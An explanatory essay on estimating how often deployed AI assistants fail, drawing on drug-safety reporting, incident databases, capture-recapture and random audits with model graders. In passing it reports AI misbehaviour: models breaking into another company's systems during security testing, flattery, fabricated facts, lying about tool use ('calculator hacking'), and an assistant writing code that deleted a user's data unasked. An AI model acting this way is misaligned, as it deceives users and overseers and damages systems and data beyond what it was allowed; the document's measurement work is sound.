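A campaign can quickly change the number of reports even when the assistant hasn't changed. If a forum asks its members to report the assistant's answers about an election and 300 do, product A's reports triple from 150 to 450. Rewards also change who reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists payment for confirmed problems as one option for public reporting schemes. Payment may attract skilled searchers, who can find flaws that ordinary users would miss. But if a searcher holds 2,000 conversations designed to make the assistant fail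 and it fails in 40 of them, the resulting 2% doesn't estimate how often it fails ordinary users.

Publicity leads people to look for failures as well as to report them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' security skills with too few safeguards, and the models compromised another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed. Problems that attract little attention may stay hidden. Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery partly because users could turn it into funny or alarming posts, whereas a flaw that affects a small group of users may never spread online.

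### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have decades of experience with voluntary reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps reports of suspected side effects going back to 1969 in a database called FAERS, which it is merging into a broader monitoring system.

Most side effects never reach such databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with more intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. A hundred reports would therefore mean about 560 reactions if 82% went unreported, and 5,000 if 98% did. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in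 which only 4% of cases reached the national reporting programme.

Under-reporting varies too much to correct by multiplying all counts by one factor. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared FAERS reports with the number of events expected from each drug's use. The share of events reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44% for statins and from 0.002% to over 100% for biological drugs. A share above 100% is possible only if some reports are duplicates or mistaken, or if the expected number is too low.

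Regulators warn against using these reports to calculate incidence, the rate at which side effects occur. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* explains that the agency doesn't receive a report of every event, that publicity and a drug's time on the market influence reporting, and that nobody has verified that the drug caused the event. A report may also list several drugs and several reactions without linking any drug to a particular reaction. The European Medicines Agency's manual *EudraVigilance* (2026) likewise advises against judging the likelihood of a reaction from the number of reports.

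What analysts can do is look for *disproportionality*, which means that one kind of complaint is unusually common among the reports for one drug. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the standard measures, including the *reporting odds ratio*. Here is how it might look for versions of an AI assistant:

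| | Privacy leaks | Other complaints |
|---|---:|---:|
| New version | 40 (a) | 160 (b) |
| Older versions | 100 (c) | 1,900 (d) |

The ratio is (a/c) / (b/d) = (40/100) / (160/1,900) = 4.75, with a 95% interval from about 3.2 to 7.1. A common rule flags a combination for review if it has at least three reports and the interval lies entirely above 1, so the company should investigate leaks in the new version.

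If users of the new version report every kind of failure twice as readily, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. However, this ratio compares one kind of complaint with others, whereas an odds ratio for thumbs ratings compares failures with successes. If engineers halved the number of other failures in the new version, b would fall to 80 and the ratio would double to 9.5, even though leaks were no more common than before.

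Cutroneo and colleagues recommend disproportionality as a first screen, followed by experts reading the individual reports. They consider the method most useful for detecting rare and unexpected reactions early, and criticise studies that use it to estimate incidence or compare the safety of drugs. De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, also says the database is less useful for comparing drugs of the same class, and that media attention and class action lawsuits influence reporting.

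### Public AI incident databases

Two large public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on news stories, so an incident usually has to interest a journalist to appear in them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six conditions for an incident to be included in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's role in it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If each condition ruled out half of the remaining incidents, fewer than 2% would be included.

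Volunteers submit stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. It had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to incidents. The OECD uses language models to sort news coverage, and articles about the same event may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart.

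To demonstrate a method for tracking trends in harm and in exposure to it, Mengesha and colleagues considered conversations in which US users sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A failure was a conversation in which the AI system encouraged these or failed to discourage them. They estimated the totals from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
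| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failure rate | 60% | 33% |

Matching entries rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' assistants and users behave like OpenAI's. Some of the 12 entries for 2025 cover many cases, and Mengesha and colleagues put the total at between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million failed conversations.

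The people who run and use these databases acknowledge such problems. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 109 new entries from February to April 2026, some of them for older incidents found through targeted searches of Balkan and other southeastern European media, so entries can rise because of the editors' searches. TIME attributes part of the 50% annual growth in reported incidents between 2022 and 2024 to increased media attention. The OECD notes that incidents have recently received more coverage but make up a smaller share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares the shares of coverage that different themes receive, so one theme's share can fall only because journalists write more about another.

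Mandatory reporting covers only a small part of AI use. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules don't reliably ensure that companies report incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold.

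In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). If companies comply, the number of known incidents may rise even if the models become safer.

### What reports can establish

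One verified report proves that a failure can happen, which may be enough reason to fix it. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a failure doesn't happen. If each failure has an independent 1% chance of being reported, a kind of failure that occurs 100 times has a 37% chance of never being reported.

After a company verifies reports and removes duplicates, the number left is also a lower bound on the number of failures. Product A's 150 distinct failed conversations mean a failure rate of at least 0.15%, though the true rate is a hundred times that. Verification matters most when failures are rare. If users also complained about 0.1% of product B's successful conversations, the company would receive about 99 mistaken reports on top of the 150 accurate ones.

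Removing duplicates matters too. In the study of self-harm, the OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

Reports can also support comparisons if users report a stable share of failures. A one-fifth fall in reports per conversation then means that the failure rate has also fallen by a fifth. Research on drug safety shows that this assumption is hard to check. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* links a rise in European reports mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other non-professionals after a change in the law. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* concludes that researchers can't separate the effects of publicity, legal changes and a drug's novelty on the number of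 reports.

An analyst can compare failure rates between groups that report unequally if the analyst can bound how much their reporting differs. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) does this using the ratio of reports to failures. Suppose a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to failures is at most b times the overall ratio. The group's failure rate is then at least β/b times the average. In the running example, personal advice makes up 10% of conversations. If it makes up 17.5% of reports, β is 1.75. If b is 1.25, advice conversations fail at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average conversation. (The true figure is 2.) But if b could be as high as 2, the bound falls below 1 and the company can't conclude that advice fails more often than average. The company can't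 determine b from the reports alone.

### Capture-recapture with two channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many in a second catch are marked. A company with two separate reporting channels can use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many failures went unreported.

Suppose that users of product A report 600 failed conversations through a link in the app and 300 by email, and that 12 conversations appear in both lists. The link caught 12 of the 300 failures that users reported by email, or 4%. If it caught 4% of all failures too, there were 600/0.04 = 15,000. In general, with n₁ and n₂ distinct failures in the two channels and m in both, the estimate is

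n₁ × n₂ / m.

Here the estimate equals the true number, but the overlap could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would have made the estimate 22,500 or 11,250.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, so that a failure reported through one is no more or less likely than others to appear in the other. Serious failures can easily break this assumption, because they give users more reason to use either channel:

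| Failures | Number | Link | Email | Both, on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious | 3,000 | 360 (12%) | 180 (6%) | 21.6 |
| Minor | 12,000 | 240 (2%) | 120 (1%) | 2.4 |
| All | 15,000 | 600 | 300 | 24 |

The totals for each channel are the same as before, but the overlap has doubled, so the estimate is 600 × 300 / 24 = 7,500, half the true number. Separate estimates for serious and minor failures would be correct if the counts matched these averages. In practice, an overlap of two or three minor failures is far too small for a reliable estimate, and the company would have to classify severity consistently in both channels.

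Dependence can also raise the estimate. Users who have reported a failure through the link may not bother to send an email. If this halves the overlap from 12 to 6, the estimate doubles to 30,000. Failing to recognise that an email and a form describe the same conversation has the same effect.

Failures that users don't notice can't appear in either channel. If users missed half of the 15,000 failures, the estimate from two otherwise independent channels would be about 7,500.

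The two public incident databases would be a poor pair of channels for this method. Mengesha and colleagues think the databases probably share many news sources, so an incident recorded in one is more likely to be recorded in the other. The large overlap would make the estimate too low. Both databases would also lack incidents that never reached the news.

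## Combining feedback with a random sample

Ratings and reports provide little information about conversations that users left without comment. But the company still has most of those conversations in its log, so it can draw some at random and have people judge them against the written standard. In such a *random audit*, failed and successful conversations are equally likely to be drawn, regardless of how users felt about them.

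With n audited conversations, the standard error of the failure rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example, 100 conversations give √(0.15 × 0.85/100), or 3.6 percentage points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 8% to 22%. That interval is wide, but in the unfavourable case, where failures are five times as likely as successes to be rated (κ = 5), the poststratified estimate from 1,840 ratings is 30 points too high. More ratings would not reduce that error, whereas auditing 1,000 conversations would lower the audit's standard error to 1.1 points.

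Judges in an audit may disagree or overlook a subtle error, and they can't read conversations that users have deleted or excluded from analysis. Audits are also slow, which is a reason to ask whether user ratings can improve the estimates from a small audit.

### Estimating κ from the audit

The odds of a thumbs-down are κ times the odds of failure, so an audit that measures the failure rate also reveals κ. In coding, 150 thumbs-down and 270 thumbs-up give odds of 0.56. If 10% of audited coding conversations failed, the odds of failure are 0.11 and κ is 5. (Comparing rated and unrated conversations within the audit would be hopeless, because 100 random conversations include only about two with ratings.)

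Estimating κ separately for each task achieves nothing, however. The correction divides the odds of a thumbs-down by κ, and κ is those same odds divided by the audited odds of failure. The ratings cancel, leaving the failure rate from the audit. They help only if the tasks share a κ, or if a multilevel model pulls their separate values together. With one κ for all three tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are roughly:

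| Task | Conversations audited | Audit alone | Audit and ratings, shared κ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 60 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Writing | 30 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Personal advice | 10 | 14.5 | 6.2 |
| All, weighted by task | 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The ratings don't improve the overall estimate, because only the audit provides information about the general level of failure. They do show how failure rates differ between tasks, which matters most for advice, where ten audited conversations are far too few. If κ varies between tasks, using a shared value will make some tasks look better than they are and others worse.

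A company could also reuse κ in later months. An audit of 1,000 conversations would put κ between about 4 and 6. The next month's ratings would then give the overall failure rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points, without a new audit, as long as κ stayed the same. If κ rose from 5 to 6 unnoticed, the estimate would be 17.4% instead of 15%. Because this κ is estimated by comparing users' thumbs with the judges' verdicts, it also reflects users' mistakes, so it can shift when the mix of failures changes.

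Kawano and colleagues tested a similar idea on census records for 1.5 million Californians. They estimated the share of people with means-tested public health coverage in each of 281 areas, using a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased opt-in sample of about 74,000. The opt-in sample was biased mainly by income, which the models did not include. The most accurate method used people's coverage, along with their age, race and sex, to model who ended up in the opt-in sample. This is possible only when both samples record the outcome, as ratings and audits do. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

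| Method | Opt-in sample off by 3 points | Off by 6 points | Off by 19 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilevel model, random sample only | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| MRP, opt-in sample only | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, selection depends on outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

MRP on the opt-in sample was useful when the bias was small, but much worse than the random sample alone when the bias was extreme. The combined method was best in all three cases, but in the extreme case its 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A more cautious method, which gave the opt-in data less weight the more they disagreed with the random sample, beat the random sample alone in the first two cases and matched it in the third. These errors are for small areas, with about 26 randomly sampled people in each, which is where the running example also shows a gain.

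### Adding the average error to the predictions

Another approach keeps the MRP predictions, wrong as they are, and uses the audit to measure how wrong they are on average. If fᵢ is the predicted chance that conversation i failed, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum covers all N conversations in the log and the second covers the n audited ones. Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*. *Prediction-powered inference*, a more recent method from machine learning, applies the same idea to the predictions of AI models.

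In the unfavourable case, the MRP predictions average 45%. In a random audit, outcomes will average about 30 points below the predictions, and subtracting this difference gives an estimate of 15%. Even badly biased predictions don't bias the result, provided the analyst finalizes them before seeing the audited outcomes.

In the example, the MRP predictions make the estimate only slightly more precise. Its standard error is the standard deviation of Yᵢ − fᵢ divided by √n. With 100 audited conversations, that is 3.5 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the audit alone. The improvement is small because MRP predicts the same failure rate for every coding conversation, so its predictions don't distinguish the ones that failed from the ones that didn't.

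A language model that reads each conversation can do better. Suppose such a *grader* catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. Its output alone would give a failure rate of 16.25%, however many conversations it read. Using its output as fᵢ in the formula removes the bias and cuts the standard error to 2.7 points, so 100 audited conversations give about the same precision as 176 would on their own.

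The doubly robust estimators that Kawano and colleagues review also add an average error to a set of predictions. But they usually measure that error on the reweighted opt-in sample, so a κ of 5 would distort this correction too.

### Auditing rated and unrated conversations at different rates

Concentrating the audit on rated conversations would do little to make the estimate more precise in the unfavourable case, even though thumbs-down ratings point to likely failures. The 1,050 thumbs-down conversations account for only 7% of the 15,000 failures. The other 13,950 are among the 98,160 conversations that nobody rated, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from that group. The estimate would still be valid if the company calculated separate failure rates for rated and unrated conversations and weighted each by its share of the log.

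Even if the company knew the outcome of every rated conversation, auditing 100 unrated ones would leave a standard error of 3.4 points. Splitting 100 audits evenly between rated and unrated conversations would raise it to 4.8, which is worse than choosing all 100 at random. The best split audits only two or three rated conversations.

Statisticians call this design *two-phase sampling*. The first phase is to collect an easily obtained signal for every conversation, and the second is to make the more laborious judgment for a subset, sampling some groups more heavily than others. The design works better with signals that are more common than ratings. In the earlier example of coding conversations, 5,700 of the 60,000 had a complaint in the user's next message, and these contained half of all failures. A random audit of 100 coding conversations has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points.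 Auditing 19 with complaints and 81 without lowers it to 2.5.

An analyst who forgets the weights will overestimate the failure rate, because the sample now contains too many failures by design. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RealCompanion* when they studied how often messages to an AI companion depend on something said in an earlier exchange. In their random sample, 3.4% of messages did, which gave them only 40 cases to study. They collected more from a second sample chosen to be rich in such cases, but used only the random sample to estimate the frequency.

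### Asking randomly chosen users

The company could instead pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, though users would still choose whether to answer. Suppose it asks about 10,000 conversations, and users answer after 30% of failures and 20% of successes. It receives 450 thumbs-down and 1,700 thumbs-up, so 21% of the ratings are negative. The response ratio is 1.5 instead of 5, and the error is 6 points instead of 30. Asking more people will not reduce the remaining error.

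Prompting does make the missing answers easier to deal with. If the ratings are accurate, the failure rate must be between 4.5% and 83%, depending on how many of the silent users' conversations failed. That range is wide, but narrower than the 1% to 99% that the voluntary ratings allowed. The company also has a list of everyone who didn't answer, so it can send some of them a reminder or audit their conversations. The covid vaccination surveys are encouraging because the small panel came much closer to the official figures than the two large surveys, even though some people at its randomly chosen addresses also refused to take part.

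A feedback prompt shown only at the end of a conversation may miss users who give up and leave before then. Prompting also doesn't reveal failures that users don't notice.

### How many conversations a rare failure needs

When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on how many failures the random sample contains. The standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1 divided by the square root of that number, so a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 failures. Sharma and colleagues found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of Claude conversations. At that rate, finding 25 cases would take about 33,000 random conversations, and the 95% interval would still run from about 0.05% to 0.11%. If a person needed five minutes to judge each conversation, the audit would take 2,750 hours. An audit of only 100 conversations would have a 93% chance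 of finding no cases.

Sampling more heavily where failures are likely can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used *importance sampling* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered version. To correct for this, they weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

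Angell and colleagues' method doesn't directly give a failure rate for a log, because that rate also depends on what users ask. They found that even innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. But a similar weighting works for audits. If the company audits conversation i with probability πᵢ, a failure found in that conversation counts as 1/πᵢ failures. One failure can greatly change the estimate if it comes from a group the company rarely audits, since a failure in a group sampled at a rate of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000.

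### Model graders and their errors

Language models make large samples affordable to grade. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1.5 million conversations and used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample this large contains about 1,140 cases, so the relative standard error from sampling is only about 3%.

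The graders' mistakes can easily be larger than that. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. If it missed a tenth of the severe ones, the true rate would be about 0.084%. The stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A grader could call many moderate cases severe and still pass this test, so passing it is weak evidence that the severe rate is accurate.

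Grader errors affect the estimate in the same way as users' rating errors, through sensitivity and specificity. When failures are rare, false alarms matter most. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of successes. If the true failure rate is 0.076%, the grader flags 0.17% of conversations, more than double the true rate, and about 59% of the flagged conversations are successes.

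People can fix much of this by checking a sample of the flagged conversations. In a million conversations, the grader would flag about 1,680, of which about 680 are real failures. By checking 300 of the flagged conversations, people could estimate the number of real failures among them with a relative standard error of about 7%. The 76 failures the grader missed are much harder to count because they are spread among more than 998,000 unflagged conversations. If people read 3,000 of these and found no failures, the failure rate among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.1%, which is more than the total rate the company is trying to measure. A company can therefore be fairly sure of a minimum rate for a rare failure, but the maximum depends on how well the grader does on test cases that people have collected.

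The wording of the grader's instructions also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor. Unless the grader can answer "no issues", it will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong.

### What companies and researchers do now

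OpenAI measures misbehaviour in its production traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They sampled user turns uniformly and had a model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the grader found 322 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 turns and 207 of lying about tools, but only 3.7 of disallowed content on self-harm. Before a release, they take recent conversations, replace the last reply with one from the new model and grade that.

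Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled items. A misbehaviour with a rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times on average in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They acknowledge that the audit would almost certainly miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

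OpenAI's results give some direct evidence for using random samples rather than samples chosen for their failures. OpenAI also tests new models on production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, and these difficult prompts in 7. The uniform sample was less reliable for exact rates. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35. Most of that error seems to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which wouldn't affect an audit of real replies.

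An audit can also go out of date quickly. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between models, though OpenAI was adjusting its system during those periods. The sample leaves out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic has let outside researchers analyse its logs through Anthropic Insights. The tool has Claude answer their questions about each conversation and releases only totals and summaries. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it for *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study of 249,834 conversations randomly sampled from Claude's consumer website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. They found *friction* in 49.7% of the conversations. Because the sample is so large, the standard error is 0.1 percentage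 points.

But friction is not the same as failure. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows a user's progress, including a vague request, and found that it often led to a better result. The model alone caused 38.6% of the friction, which comes to 19% of all conversations. In another 42% of the friction, a vague request and the model's misreading of it made each other worse. Counting those cases as failures too would raise the failure rate to 40% of conversations. The choice of definition therefore matters about two hundred times as much as sampling error.

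The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten public conversations. Agreement was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten. A perfect score would have been weak evidence even on ten new conversations, since a grader that is right 75% of the time gets all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

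Outside researchers could not check further because nobody reads the conversations behind the totals. This protects users' privacy, but Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that it makes badly worded questions hard to catch. Some questions that worked well on public conversations gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Researchers also cannot use the difference estimator, because it needs trusted judgments of a random sample from the same log.

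### What feedback adds to a graded log

A company that can grade a random sample of its log can estimate how often its assistant falls short of a written standard without using voluntary ratings. But users know things that a grader doesn't. *MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 conversations in which users had given a satisfaction rating and a note on the outcome. It counted 45 failures, most of which were recognisable only when the note was read with the transcript. In 11 of the 45, users were dissatisfied but gave no reason. A grader with only the transcript might well have passed many of these.

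Some of the missing facts lie outside the conversation. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant wrote code that removed entire rows without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and then reported that all their data was gone. Before that message, the mistake would have been difficult to detect.

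Reactions like this can also reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to look for. Sheahan had models search for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether the assistant was to blame. One user grew annoyed because the assistant had ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each message was harmless alone, so a grader that judged them one at a time would probably have missed the problem.

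Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's written rules for its models. They are a good place to look for failures, but sampling them more heavily hardly improves an estimate of the overall failure rate. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations and 1% of all conversations broke the rules, sampling the two groups at the best rates would reduce the number of audits needed for the same precision by only about 1%. The complaint about the macro is more useful as a description of what can go wrong. The company can add unrequested deletion to the list of failures its grader checks for, then measure how often it happens in a random sample.
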